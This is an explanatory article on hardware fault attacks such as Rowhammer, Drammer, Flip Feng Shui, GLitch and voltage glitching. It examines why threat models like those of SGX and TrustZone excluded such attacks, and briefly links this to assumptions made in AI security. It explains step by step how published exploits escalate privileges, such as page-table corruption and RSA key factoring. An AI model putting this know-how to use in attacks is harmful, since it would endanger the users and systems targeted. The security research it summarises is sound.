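# Hardware fault attacks that no longer need physical access, and the AI threat models that assume similar barriers

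## Why fault attacks were thought to need physical access

In a fault attack, someone deliberately makes hardware compute or store a wrong value and uses the result to break security. A single small error can be enough. If a processor skips the instruction that rejects an unsigned program, the program runs. If it makes an error while signing a message with RSA, a widely used signature method, an attacker can sometimes calculate the secret key from the faulty signature. These attacks can work even if the software has no bugs.

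*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) traces fault attacks to work by Boneh and colleagues, after which researchers studied them mostly on smartcards and other small embedded chips. Few people outside that field worried about them, because the attacker needed physical access to the target (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020, *Plundervolt*). That changed in 2014 with Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring memory very often. From 2017 researchers also caused faults through the clock and voltage controls that chips expose to their own software, and they have since extended fault attacks to the kind of graphics processors that run AI models. People who secure AI systems make similar assumptions about who can access the hardware, the model's weights or the training data, and fault attacks are a well-documented case of such an assumption failing.

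### On the bench

A chip computes correctly only within a certain range of voltage, clock speed and temperature. Signals have to travel through the circuit and settle before each clock tick. An attacker can make one tick come too early (a clock glitch) or briefly drop the supply voltage so that the signals travel too slowly (a voltage glitch). Either way, some part of the circuit picks up a stale value, and the chip continues computing with it. Heating or cooling the chip beyond its range can also cause errors, as can focusing a laser on the silicon.

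Physical fault injection takes patience and usually soldering. *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) lists the obstacles: the attacker needs fault-injection equipment and may have to reverse-engineer the board to find the right pins, and the chip may be covered in hardened epoxy or hard to reach. The attacker also has a fair chance of destroying the target. Chen and colleagues attacked Intel processors by wiring a small controller to the line that carries voltage commands, and lost a motherboard when they accidentally short-circuited that line.

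Physical attacks can be cheap. One group's controller cost about $30 and needed two wires. Another group eavesdropped on an Intel machine's memory traffic with a signal analyser priced at $170,000. Both attacks began with someone opening the case.

### Threat models and exclusions

A threat model is a statement of which attackers and abilities a system should withstand and which are out of scope. Those out of scope are called exclusions, and every design has some. ARM (2009), whose processor designs are used in most phones, explained why in a white paper on its security technology, TrustZone. Someone will always be willing to spend enough to break a given scheme, so a designer has to choose which assets to protect and against which attacks. ARM called this choice perhaps the most critical part of the design process, and recommended stating the goal as the minimum number of days and dollars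 that a given attack on a given asset should take.

Reading the exclusions that ARM and Intel wrote takes some background on how processors divide up their software and their memory.

Processors run software at different privilege levels, which Intel calls rings. Applications run in ring 3 and can use only what the operating system grants them. The core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in ring 0 together with its drivers and controls the hardware. On a machine that hosts several virtual computers, a hypervisor controls their kernels, and the firmware that starts the machine has more power still. Programs run by root, the administrator account on Linux, are ordinary applications, but root can usually load a driver into the kernel. Intel (2015), in a tutorial on its protected environment SGX (Software Guard Extensions), explained that the rings protect the operating system from applications,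 and applications from each other, only until a malicious program exploits a flaw and gains full privileges. Software normally needs kernel or root rights to change a chip's clock and voltage settings, so attacks that use those settings start from high privilege.

Main memory is on separate chips and is much slower than the processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in its own small, fast memories, called caches. It moves data in and out of them in fixed-size blocks (512 bits in Intel's design). When a program reads the same address twice in quick succession, the second read normally comes from the cache and never reaches the memory chip. An attacker who wants to disturb the chip by accessing it repeatedly has to get around the cache. Caches also matter for physical attacks, because cached data stays inside the processor package, while data in main memory has to cross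 wires on the board that a person with a probe can tap.

A trusted execution environment protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe the setting as a computer on which all the privileged software, including the kernel and hypervisor, may be malicious. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal and a secure world. NCC Group's *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)* explains that with SGX, one processor can hold many separate protected areas, called enclaves, each of which shields part of an application. Intel (2016) told developers that an enclave's contents stay protected when the operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware is compromised. The designers were most concerned with an attacker who has kernel privileges, because such an attacker already controls everything on an ordinary computer but is not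 supposed to be able to read an enclave's contents.

### TrustZone: hack, shack and lab

ARM sorted attacks into three classes. In a hack attack, the attacker can only run software, such as malware that the user downloads. A shack attack (as in Radio Shack, the electronics chain) is low-budget hardware work by someone who has the device. They might tap its signals, use its debug port or force a pin to a high or low voltage, but they cannot get inside the chip packages. In a lab attack, the attacker has electron microscopes and can attach microscopic probes to the silicon or "glitch a running circuit using lasers or other techniques". ARM noted that lab attacks "are outside of the scope of the protection" that TrustZone provides. For assets that did need physical protection, ARM suggested adding a smartcard.

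The reasoning was economic and, for 2009, sensible. A lab attack is expensive and opens one device. If every device holds its own secret, the attacker learns nothing about the next one. ARM worried more about the class break, where costly research on a few devices yields a cheap method that works on a whole generation.

ARM classified glitching by the tools it then seemed to require, which is the weak point in its scheme. Its "remote attacker" has no physical access and relies on software vulnerabilities and user error, and none of the three classes covers someone who glitches a circuit using software alone. Such an attack has the effect of a lab attack but costs no more than a hack attack. It is also a class break in ARM's sense, because code costs nothing to copy. Per-device secrets help much less, since the same code can run on each device and extract its secret. Tang and colleagues broke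 TrustZone on a Nexus 6 phone in 2017 without a lab.

### SGX: the edge of the processor package

In the 2013 paper *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, Intel engineers McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues list four main security properties of SGX. Three of them apply only to software attacks: confidentiality, integrity and protection against replay (feeding an enclave old data as if it were new). The paper states the first as "SGX provides confidentiality of code/data of an enclave instance from software attacks."

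Yet the design did account for some physical attacks. When enclave data leaves the caches for main memory, the processor encrypts it and adds an integrity check, so that someone probing the memory can neither read it nor alter it unnoticed. Intel stated the rule on a 2015 slide: "Security perimeter is the CPU package boundary". In analyzing its memory encryption, the company assumed an adversary with physical access who could record everything in memory, change any chosen bits there and control the operating system. The adversary's one limit was that he "cannot read/modify on-die values" such as the encryption keys.

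The software adversaries in the same tutorial are also strong. One that controls the operating system can write to any register that the hardware has not locked, and can "cause reset and control power states". But Intel's list does not include the ability to make the processor itself calculate wrongly. Plundervolt later did that by writing to an undocumented register that lowers the processor's voltage. Intel had therefore given its hypothetical attacker much of the access needed to cause such a fault without listing the fault. The assumption that software adversaries could not cause one was unstated, which makes it harder to spot than a written exclusion. Intel did write an exclusion for attackers who infer secrets from power, timing and cache statistics, stating that "SGX does not defend against this adversary".

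The scope also varied by objective. Intel promised to protect code running in an enclave against software attackers. Attestation gives a remote party signed proof that a particular enclave is running on genuine hardware, and Intel aimed to stop "skilled hardware" attackers as well as software attackers from forging it.

People read SGX's scope differently. Murdock and colleagues wrote that Intel had designed it to withstand adversaries with unrestricted physical access, such as an untrusted cloud provider. Microsoft advertised it as protection against malicious insiders, and Fortanix, which makes software for SGX, told customers they no longer had to trust their infrastructure provider with access to their applications. Chen and colleagues, who collected these statements, reported their two-wire attack to Intel in March 2020. Intel replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal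 hardware" was "out of scope for SGX threat model".

Intel's answer fits the narrow wording of the 2013 and 2015 documents better than its critics allow. Those documents promised to protect data in memory from physical attacks, and the computation itself from software attacks. But a customer who had seen the slide about the package boundary had some reason to expect more, because the slide doesn't show that the circuits inside the boundary depend on a voltage regulator outside it. Intel has kept to its position. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) reported in October that academics had decrypted SGX data on machines with DDR4 memory. Intel again replied that such physical attacks were out of scope, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

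### What "physical access" bundles together

Physical access supplied four things for a fault attack, which together make up the access requirement.

| Part | What the attacker needs | How an attacker at the bench gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | An interface to the hardware | Opens the case and attaches wires, or aims a laser at the chip |
| Privilege | The rights to use that interface | Needs no rights in the software; holding the device is enough |
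| Intensity | Enough stress to cause a fault | Brings a power supply, clock source or laser, and mainly has to avoid destroying the chip |
| Precision | A useful target, hit at a useful moment | Watches the device's signals and times the glitch to match |

An attacker who works through software has to find a substitute for each of these, and the substitutes are often worse. CLKSCREW, the attack by Tang and colleagues, replaced the soldered wires with the phone's own frequency and voltage regulators. This solved the problem of reach but required privileges that a bench attacker never needed, because only a malicious kernel driver could give the commands. The attack could reach the necessary intensity because the regulators accepted settings far outside the vendor's recommended range. Precision became harder because the attacking code ran on the same chip as its victim, alongside the rest of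 the operating system, and had to keep running through the fault it was causing.

Rowhammer, by contrast, needs almost no privileges because an ordinary program can carry it out. But the attacker must access memory extremely often and then hope that the bits that flip are useful.

Later attacks also removed some parts of the requirement and kept others. An attack needs all four parts, so a defence that reliably denies any one of them is enough. A headline about an attack needing "no physical access" therefore mostly concerns reach, and leaves open how much privilege, intensity and precision the attacker still needs.

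### Three meanings of "remote"

Researchers often call software-based fault attacks remote, and they use the word for quite different situations.

Sometimes "remote" means that the attacker never touches the machine but already runs code on it with high privilege. For example, an intruder who has taken over a server's operating system can, as root, lower the processor's voltage while an enclave is computing. Tang and colleagues use the word this way when they write that CLKSCREW makes remote exploitation possible. They are right, but the attacker must first get a malicious driver into the phone's kernel, which is itself a serious attack.

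In other work, the attack code is JavaScript in a web page. When the victim opens the page, the browser runs the code in a sandbox with almost no privileges, but the code can still access memory fast enough to flip bits.

In the strictest sense of "remote", the attacker runs no code on the victim's machine and only sends network packets, for instance to a server whose network card writes incoming data straight into memory. ARM's 2009 description of a remote attacker doesn't cover this case, because that attacker got malicious code onto the device through a download or the browser.

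## How repeated memory accesses flip bits in nearby rows

The first Rowhammer attacks came from ordinary programs already running on the victim's machine. Such a program can only read and write its own data, but the bits it flips may belong to other programs or to the kernel. The flips happen because of how memory chips store bits.

### Cells, rows and refresh

A computer's main memory is normally DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). It stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor represents the bit by the presence or absence of a small electric charge. The transistor is a switch that connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The cells form a grid, and a wire called a wordline runs along each row. Raising a wordline's voltage switches on every transistor in its row at once.

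Each group of rows, called a bank, has a single row buffer. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 2 GB memory with eight banks of about 32,000 rows, where each row holds 8 KB. To read even one byte, the memory controller (a circuit that usually sits inside the processor) has to activate the whole row. It raises the wordline, and the charge from all the row's cells flows into the row buffer. This empties the cells, so the buffer immediately writes the values back. Further reads from the same row come straight from the buffer. Before the controller can activate another row in that bank, it has to close the current one by lowering the wordline.

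Capacitors lose their charge over time. The standard for DDR3, the common memory generation of the early 2010s, requires a cell to hold its value for at least 64 ms, and the controller refreshes every row once in that time. A refresh is electrically the same as an activation. In both, the chip reads the row and writes it back at full charge.

Rowhammer works because each time a wordline's voltage goes up and down, some cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge a little faster. One activation makes no difference, but if a program activates the same row often enough before the neighbours' next refresh, a cell in one of them can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value and writes it back. The repeatedly activated row is called the aggressor, and the row whose bits flip is the victim. The aggressor's own bits don't flip because every activation recharges its cells.

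Kim and colleagues did not examine the silicon itself, so they offered only possible physical causes. Changing the voltage of one wordline may induce noise in the next and briefly half-open its transistors. Charge might also leak through tiny unintended connections between cells, or energetic charge carriers might enter neighbouring rows. Miniaturization had made the problem worse because smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together.

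### How many activations it takes

A DDR3 chip needs roughly 50 ns to open and close a row, so one row can be activated about 1.28 million times in a 64 ms refresh window (64 ms ÷ 50 ns). Kim and colleagues saw a bit flip after as few as 139,000 activations, about a ninth of that maximum. At full speed, an attacker can make 139,000 activations in about 7 ms.

That figure comes from laboratory tests in which the researchers mounted memory modules on programmable boards and controlled every access. They tested 129 modules from three manufacturers, and 110 of them failed, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The oldest module that failed was made in 2010. The researchers measured the minimum number of activations for only two other modules, which needed 155,000 and 284,000.

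An ordinary program accesses memory more slowly than a test board, but still fast enough to flip bits. On an Intel Haswell processor, a program by Kim and colleagues accessed memory 12.3 million times per second, alternating between two rows. That is at most 394,000 activations per row in each refresh window, and it flipped more than 11,000 bits in each of two runs. On an AMD processor, the program ran at about half that speed, at most about 195,000 activations per row, and flipped 59 bits in total on the same module.

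Manufacturers had known for decades that cells could disturb each other, and they tested for it. One factory test, also called "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times, which is far too few to trigger these bit flips. Looking for leaky cells would not have helped much either. When Kim and colleagues left a module unrefreshed for ten seconds, about a million cells lost their value, but only 700 of them were among the roughly one million that hammering could flip.

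The most useful finding for an attacker was that the flips repeat. In three modules that the researchers tested ten times, between 73% and 78% of the vulnerable cells flipped every time. Nearly all of them flipped in only one direction, because hammering only drains charge. An attacker can therefore look for a vulnerable cell first and then decide what data to put there.

### Getting past the cache

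The processor's cache normally serves repeated reads, so they don't reach memory. Kim and colleagues avoided this with clflush, an instruction on Intel and AMD processors that removes a chosen block of data from the cache. Their program reads two addresses, flushes both from the cache and repeats.

The program needs two addresses in different rows of the same bank so that each read forces the controller to close one row and open the other. With only one address, the row would stay open, and the chip would serve every read from the row buffer without activating the row again. Kim and colleagues ran a single-address version as a control, and no bits flipped.

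Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published the first working exploits on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. They were surprised that ordinary programs could use clflush. Few programs outside the kernel have a legitimate need for it, and an operating system had no way to block it. Flushing was the easiest way to bypass the cache, but other researchers soon managed without it.

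In single-sided hammering, the simplest version of the attack, the victim row has an aggressor on only one side. The second address can be anywhere else in the bank, since it only serves to push the first row out of the buffer. Seaborn and Dullien got more flips with double-sided hammering, which uses the rows directly above and below the victim so that every activation disturbs it. On many machines this was the only way to flip a bit in reasonable time, and on one particularly fragile machine they saw more than 25 flips in a single row.

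Double-sided hammering requires more knowledge of the memory layout than single-sided hammering, for which an attacker can pick pairs of addresses at random. On a machine with 16 banks, one pair in 16 will share a bank. To hit both neighbours of a row, the attacker has to know which addresses are physically adjacent, and the operating system normally hides this from programs. But Linux had a file called pagemap that listed the physical location of a program's data, and a program could also ask for "huge pages", 2 MB blocks that are contiguous in physical memory. On one laptop model, Seaborn and Dullien worked out from the locations of the flips that adjacent rows were 256 KB apart.

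### The first exploits

A random flipped bit will usually crash a program or do nothing. Kim and colleagues believed that "with some engineering effort" someone could use flips to take over a system, but they left this to others. Intel had been filing patent applications on "row hammer" since at least 2012, but according to the abstract of a 2015 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, most people still saw only a reliability problem and thought that chance made exploitation impractical.

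Seaborn and Dullien tested 29 laptops using random address pairs and saw bit flips on 15, though they warned that the sample was not representative. They then wrote two exploits that handled the unpredictability of the flips in different ways.

Their first target was Native Client, Google's sandbox for running machine code in the Chrome browser. Native Client checks a program's code before running it and rejects anything unsafe. For example, jumps may only go to addresses that are multiples of 32, so that a program can't jump into the middle of an instruction. The exploit fills 250 MB of memory with copies of an approved jump sequence, so it doesn't have to place one on a particular vulnerable cell. It then hammers at random until a bit flips in one of the copies. If the flip changes which register (a small storage slot in the processor) supplies the address, the program can jump anywhere,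 including to forbidden instructions hidden inside harmless ones. The exploit can use 13% of the possible flips. Because the program can read its own code, it can check whether a flip is useful and keep hammering if not.

The second exploit gives a normal Linux program access to all of physical memory by attacking the page tables. The kernel divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB. Programs use virtual addresses, and the page tables record which physical page each address maps to. Only the kernel may write to these tables, because whoever controls them can read and change any part of physical memory.

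The program first hammers its own memory until it finds a bit that flips in a useful position. In a 64-bit page table entry, bit 12 is the lowest bit of the physical page number, so flipping it redirects the entry to another page that exists. Flipping bit 51 from 0 to 1 would be useless because the entry would point beyond the end of the machine's memory. After finding a suitable bit, the program keeps the aggressor rows and returns the vulnerable page to the kernel. It then makes the kernel create many page tables by mapping the same file into its address space thousands of times. On the test machine, filling 3 GB this way took about three seconds.

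The kernel will probably put one of the new page tables in the vulnerable page. The program hammers again, and if the bit flips, an entry in that table points to a different physical page. Since page tables now take up most of memory, this other page is probably a page table too. The program can then write to one of its own page tables and gain access to any physical page. Seaborn and Dullien used this access to write their own code over part of ping, a standard tool that runs with root privileges.

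The exploit may not always work. It ran on a machine doing little else, and a bit flip in the wrong data can crash the machine.

### Drammer: placing the target exactly

*Drammer* (van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2016) removed much of this guesswork on Android phones, where researchers had doubted that Rowhammer would work at all. The attacker is an app with no permissions on a fully updated phone. On most phones at the time, the app could not flush the cache properly, because only the kernel can do that on 32-bit ARM processors. It also could not read the pagemap file, which Linux had by then closed to ordinary programs, or use huge pages, which standard Android did not offer.

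Android let any app request memory that bypassed the cache and was physically contiguous. It did this to support the phone's camera, display and graphics processor, which access memory directly instead of going through the main processor. With this memory, an app didn't need the clflush instruction and could work out which rows were neighbours.

The app begins by claiming all the 4 MB blocks it can get and hammering them to find bits that flip. After that it relies on a rule of the Linux memory allocator, which always serves a request from the smallest free block that is large enough. The steps are as follows:

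1. The app uses up all free blocks the size of a row.
2. It releases the 4 MB block that contains a suitable vulnerable bit and immediately fills this space with row-sized blocks.
3. It releases the one row-sized block with the vulnerable bit in it.
4. It makes the kernel create page tables, which take 4 KB each, until they have filled all the smaller gaps. The next page table has to go into the vulnerable row.

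The app still owns the rows on both sides and can hammer from there. Before hammering, it arranges for the entry it will corrupt to point to a page whose number differs from the page table's own only in the bit that will flip. In an example from van der Veen and colleagues, the entry points to page 397. When a single bit flips from 1 to 0, the entry points to page 389, which is the page table itself. The app can then edit the table, search the kernel's memory for the record of its own user rights and make itself root.

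Bits flipped in 17 of 21 phones with 32-bit processors and in one of six newer 64-bit phones. The sample was lopsided, since 15 of the 21 were the same model, the LG Nexus 5, and had been used heavily in earlier research. Even among these 15, the number of flips ranged from 0 to 747,013. Only about 6% of flips were usable for the attack, but every phone with flips had some usable ones. The researchers calculated that the whole attack would take less than 30 seconds on the most vulnerable phone and a little over 15 minutes on the slowest.

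### Flip Feng Shui: attacking another virtual machine

In a cloud data centre, several customers' virtual machines often share one physical computer, and the hypervisor keeps their memory separate. In *Flip Feng Shui*, Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) used one virtual machine to change data in another. They relied on memory deduplication, a feature that saves space by keeping only one physical copy of identical pages.

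The attacker rents a virtual machine, claims nearly all of its memory and hammers it to find vulnerable bits. In the version that Razavi and colleagues built, the host and the virtual machine both used huge pages automatically, so the attacker could tell which rows were adjacent. The attacker then picks a page with known contents in the victim's machine and writes an exact copy of it onto the vulnerable location. Deduplication finds the two identical pages and makes both machines share one of them. The attacker's page is the one kept if events happen in the right order, which in that version required the attacker's machine to start before the victim's.

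If the attacker wrote to the shared page, the host would first make a separate copy, and the victim's data would stay the same. According to VUSec's *Flip Feng Shui* project page, a bit flip in the memory chip does not trigger a copy, so the victim's data changes.

The choice of target was clever. SSH, the usual program for logging in to servers remotely, keeps a file of RSA public keys and admits anyone who has a matching private key. An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a large number n, the product of two primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can calculate the private key, but for an n of 2,048 bits, a common size, this is not feasible. Changing one bit of n gives a new number n′, which behaves much like a random odd number and is unlikely to be a product of two large primes. A random number of 1,024 bits has between six and seven different prime factors on average, and some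 of them are usually small enough to find quickly. Once the attacker has all the factors, the new private key is

d′ = e⁻¹ mod λ(n′),

where λ(n′) is a number that is easy to calculate from the factors of n′. The attacker can then log in with unmodified SSH software.

Razavi and colleagues estimated that a random bit flip makes a key of 1,024 to 2,048 bits easy to factor in 12% to 22% of cases. Those odds are high enough for an attack because the attacker can choose among many vulnerable bits. If each flip has an independent 12% chance of working, an attacker with 36 to choose from has a 99% chance that at least one will work. The attacker can do all the factoring before placing the victim's page so that the right bit flips. On the test machine, the researchers found vulnerable cells for 29,524 of the 32,768 bit positions in a page.

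They used the same method to attack software updates on Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux. One flip changed the web address from which the victim downloaded updates, and another weakened the key used to verify them. They wrote that cryptographic software had no defense against this because "bit flipping is not part of their threat model".

It is less clear how many clouds were exposed. Razavi and colleagues called deduplication common practice in public clouds, but the Drammer paper, which Razavi co-authored and which appeared two months later, notes that it was off by default on Linux and unavailable on Amazon's EC2 cloud.

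### What the attacker still needed

Reaching the memory was no longer an obstacle in any of these attacks, because every program can read memory. The only privilege the attacker still needed was the right to run ordinary code on the victim's machine, whether as a program, an app or a virtual machine. Sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors exist to contain exactly this kind of attacker, so their threat models already included one. But the designers hadn't accounted for the attacker's ability to change memory without writing to it. As Seaborn and Dullien put it, Native Client assumed that memory locations don't change unless something writes to them.

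How readily bits flipped depended on the chip and on having a fast way to bypass the cache. Nineteen of the modules Kim and colleagues tested showed no flips, and neither did nine of the 27 phones. Seaborn and Dullien saw none on their desktop machines, possibly because those had error-correcting memory. They cautioned that such results don't prove a machine is safe, since a better hammering pattern might still cause flips.

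Corrupting a specific target took the most work because attackers could not choose which memory cells were vulnerable. They had to search for vulnerable cells and then move the target data there, usually with the help of an operating system feature. Vendors could restrict the features that attackers used. Google banned the clflush instruction from Native Client, and after Drammer it prepared an Android patch to restrict apps' access to contiguous memory. Van der Veen told Ars Technica, in *Using Rowhammer Bitflips To Root Android Phones Is Now A Thing*, that he still expected to find bit flips on patched phones, and that exploiting them would be "harder, but probably not impossible".

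## Flipping bits from a web page

JavaScript in a web page runs without the user installing or approving anything, and even an advertisement on a legitimate site can carry it. Browsers therefore confine it tightly, and for a time the limits seemed to rule out Rowhammer. A script can't use clflush, so the cache serves its repeated reads instead of memory. It also can't see memory addresses. It knows an element's position in its own array, but not where the array lies in the memory chip, so it can't tell which rows are neighbours. Timing can reveal some of this, but in 2015 browser makers made JavaScript's clock coarser after researchers had used it to spy on the cache.

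### Rowhammer.js: emptying the cache by reading

*Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) removes data from the cache by reading other data. A cache consists of many small sets, and a block's physical address determines which set it goes into. In the largest cache of an Intel processor, a set typically has room for 12 or 16 blocks. When a set is full, loading another block pushes out (evicts) one already there. A program can therefore evict its target by reading enough other addresses that belong to the same set, and the next read of the target has to go to memory.

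Rowhammer needs cache eviction to be both fast and reliable, which was difficult to achieve. On older processors, which evict the block that has gone unused for longest, a program just has to read one more address than the cache set can hold. Intel's newer processors follow undocumented rules. On a Haswell machine, reading 17 addresses once each took 307 ns and evicted the target 74% of the time. With 20 addresses, the rate rose to 99.8%, but the time rose to 934 ns, compared with 60 ns for hammering with clflush. In this test, 81% of the bit flips came from access patterns that evicted the target at least 99.75% of the time.

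Gruss and colleagues spent more than six days testing 18,293 patterns on three machines. One of the best reads 17 addresses in overlapping pairs, repeating each pair before moving on. It makes 68 reads but takes only 180 ns, and it evicts the target 99.98% of the time. The extra reads save time because they keep most of the 17 addresses cached, so only about five reads per eviction miss the cache.

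This was still three times slower than clflush, but bits in some memory modules flipped at much lower speeds. On one laptop, they flipped even when each round of hammering took 1.5 µs. The researchers estimated that this allowed about 21,500 accesses per row in a 64 ms refresh window, less than a sixth of the lowest count at which Kim and colleagues had measured flips. Hammering from both sides reduces the number of accesses needed, but the laptop's memory was presumably also much weaker.

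Eviction also got around Google's ban on clflush in Native Client. Gruss and colleagues flipped bits inside that sandbox with ordinary reads, which made Seaborn and Dullien's escape possible again.

### Finding neighbouring rows

A script can't request huge pages, but when one running in Firefox or Chrome created a large array, Linux put it on 2 MB pages where it could. Within such a page, the last 21 bits of the virtual and physical addresses are the same, because 2²¹ bytes is 2 MB. The script therefore only has to find where each page begins, which it can do by timing its memory accesses. Linux assigns physical memory when a program first touches a page, and this causes a delay that the script can detect even with a coarser clock.

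On the test machines, each 2 MB page spanned 16 row positions, 128 KB apart. The script could hammer the rows on both sides of a victim row within one page. It could also hammer the two outermost rows to flip bits in the adjacent 2 MB of physical memory, which might belong to the kernel.

To build its eviction pattern, the script also needs the rule the processor uses to distribute addresses over the slices of its largest cache. Intel kept this rule secret, but researchers had already worked it out. A timing test shows which 2 MB pages match. On an unfamiliar machine, the script first tries the patterns that worked in the laboratory, which takes a few seconds. If none works, it can build a new one by trial and error, which may take more than 40 minutes.

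### Bit flips, but no measured takeover

Gruss and colleagues first tested eviction in native code (machine code running outside a browser), and then in JavaScript.

| Test machine | Memory | Native code with eviction | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandy Bridge laptop | Samsung DDR3 | Flips at default settings | No separate result |
| Ivy Bridge laptop | Samsung DDR3 | Flips at default settings | Flips at default settings |
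| Haswell desktop | Kingston DDR3 | Flips only with refreshes about three times further apart | Needs a slightly longer interval still |
| Skylake desktop | Crucial DDR4 | Flips at default settings | No separate result |

On the Haswell machine, even clflush caused no flips at the default refresh rate. Some computer gamers lengthen the refresh interval for speed, but most people never change it. The researchers also compared the methods on a pair of addresses they already knew to be vulnerable, so their counts don't show how long a web page would take to find a vulnerable cell on a stranger's machine. The Ivy Bridge result matters most because it shows that JavaScript can flip bits on an ordinary laptop at its default settings.

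The evidence for a complete takeover is weaker, although Gruss and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the attack can "gain unrestricted access to systems of website visitors". The proposed exploit adapts Seaborn and Dullien's attack on page tables. Gruss and colleagues estimate a one-in-three chance that a group of new page tables lands in the 2 MB region with the vulnerable bit. When the bit flips again, the corrupted entry has almost a one-in-three chance of pointing to another of the attacker's page tables. Each attempt would succeed about one time in nine, and the script can try again.

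They write that their proof of concept works in Firefox on recent Linux systems, but not in Chrome, which allocates memory differently. They don't report how often it took over a machine or how long it needed to do so. Kaveh Razavi, one of the researchers behind Flip Feng Shui, told The Register in *Dedupe, dedupe, dedupe dedupe dedupe... Who snuck in to attack Microsoft Edge?* (2016) that nobody had yet shown browser exploitation to be practical. He had an interest in saying so because he was presenting a rival attack, but the missing success rate supports his claim.

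### Dedup Est Machina: taking over Microsoft Edge

Dedup Est Machina, by Razavi's group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes an attack on the Edge browser on Windows 10, which at the time used memory deduplication by default. The attackers used this merging of identical pages to discover secrets, whereas Flip Feng Shui used it to put a victim's data on a vulnerable cell.

Writing to a merged page takes longer because the system has to copy it first. In *On the Effectiveness of Same-Domain Memory Deduplication*, Costi, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2022) later measured an average of 61 µs for such a write on Windows, compared with 6 µs for a normal one. A script can therefore fill a page with a guess, wait for the system to merge duplicates, and write to the page. A slow write means another page had the same content.

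The attackers needed the address of some program code and the address of data they controlled. Windows randomizes both, a defence called address space layout randomization (ASLR). According to a C3Subtitles transcript of a talk by members of the team, the code address had 19 unknown bits. Testing every possibility at once would take 2¹⁹ pages of 4 KB each, or 2 GB of memory. The attackers reduced the memory needed by making the browser store the address across a page boundary, so they could guess one part first and then the rest.

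The data address had 24 unknown bits, for which the same method would need 64 GB. The team instead used a birthday attack, as they explain in the abstract printed in the Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Innovative Research*. The attack is named after the fact that two people in a fairly small group will probably share a birthday. A script that creates many secret addresses needs far fewer guesses, because a match with any one of them is enough.

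With both addresses, the script could build a fake object inside its own data. JavaScript has no way to refer to such an object, so the researchers used Rowhammer to flip one bit in a real reference and make it point to the fake. The script could then read and write anywhere in the browser's memory. The researchers also extended the attack to nginx, a widely used web server.

VUSec's *Dedup Est Machina* project page describes an attack on Edge "with all the defenses up" and without any software vulnerability. This is true of the software, and the attack did get from a web page to browser takeover, but the PC's memory ran at a reduced refresh rate. Frigo, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018) explain in *Grand Pwning Unit* that the team could not flip bits at the default rate because Windows did not supply huge pages, so the script could not work out which rows to hammer on both sides of a victim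 row. Three of the four researchers behind the 2018 paper had also worked on the Edge attack, so their account is well informed.

Frigo and colleagues report that the attack took 823 seconds, including 743 spent finding the addresses. According to Costi and colleagues, Windows checks for duplicates only every 15 minutes, so the reported duration may not include waiting time.

### GLitch: hammering with a phone's graphics processor

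Phones seemed less vulnerable than PCs to attacks from web pages. Drammer had needed an installed app with access to uncached memory, and the alternative, evicting data from an ARM processor's large cache, was too slow to flip bits. Frigo and colleagues measured 697 ns per access with eviction, while Drammer had found that flips required about 260 ns or less per access.

The GLitch attack used the graphics processor (GPU) instead. In a phone, the GPU is on the same chip as the main processor and shares its DRAM. WebGL, a standard browser feature for 3D graphics, lets a web page run small programs called shaders on the GPU. Shaders can read images, called textures, from memory.

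The GPU in the Nexus 5, an Adreno 330, has two caches of only 1 KB and 32 KB, and both always evict the block they loaded first. Frigo and colleagues worked this out by running test shaders and reading the chip's performance counters. Because the rule never varies, an attacker can choose reads that are certain to reach memory. Their shader cycles through nine addresses, four in the two aggressor rows and five in other banks to push older data out of the cache. It hits an aggressor row about every 180 ns, which is fast enough to flip bits.

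The shader finds adjacent rows by timing its reads. On this phone, 64 KB of contiguous memory fills the same row number in all eight banks. The shader reads 15 consecutive pages over and over. If they are physically contiguous, each bank can keep one row open, and the reads are fast. If they are scattered, some banks have to keep switching rows, which slows the reads. Beforehand, the attacker uses up the small free blocks, as in Drammer, so that Linux has to supply larger contiguous ones.

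The researchers flipped bits on all three phones they tried: a Nexus 5, an HTC One M8 and an LG G2. On the Nexus 5, the first flip from 1 to 0 took 26 seconds on average, and about 24 more followed each minute. Flips from 0 to 1 occurred about five times per minute.

The exploit depends on how Firefox stores array elements. Each element has 64 bits, and the first 32 of these, the tag, indicate whether the element is a number or the address of an object. Flipping one bit in the tag can turn an address into a number, or a number into an address. GLitch works in three steps:

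1. The script stores a reference to an object on a vulnerable cell. A flip from 1 to 0 turns it into a number, which the script can read, and this reveals the object's address.
2. The script writes a number that it has chosen, and a flip from 0 to 1 turns this number into the address of a fake text string. By reading the string, the script can read memory that it should have no access to.
3. With what it has learned, the script builds a fake data buffer and uses another flip to obtain a reference to it. It can then also write anywhere in the browser's memory.

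GLitch succeeded in 15 of 17 runs on the Nexus 5. In the other two, a bit did not flip, but nothing crashed. Successful runs took 116 seconds on average, ranging from 47 to 586, and gave the attacker control of the browser's memory. An attacker could then use that control to run their own code. Frigo and colleagues did not take over the phone itself, which Drammer had done.

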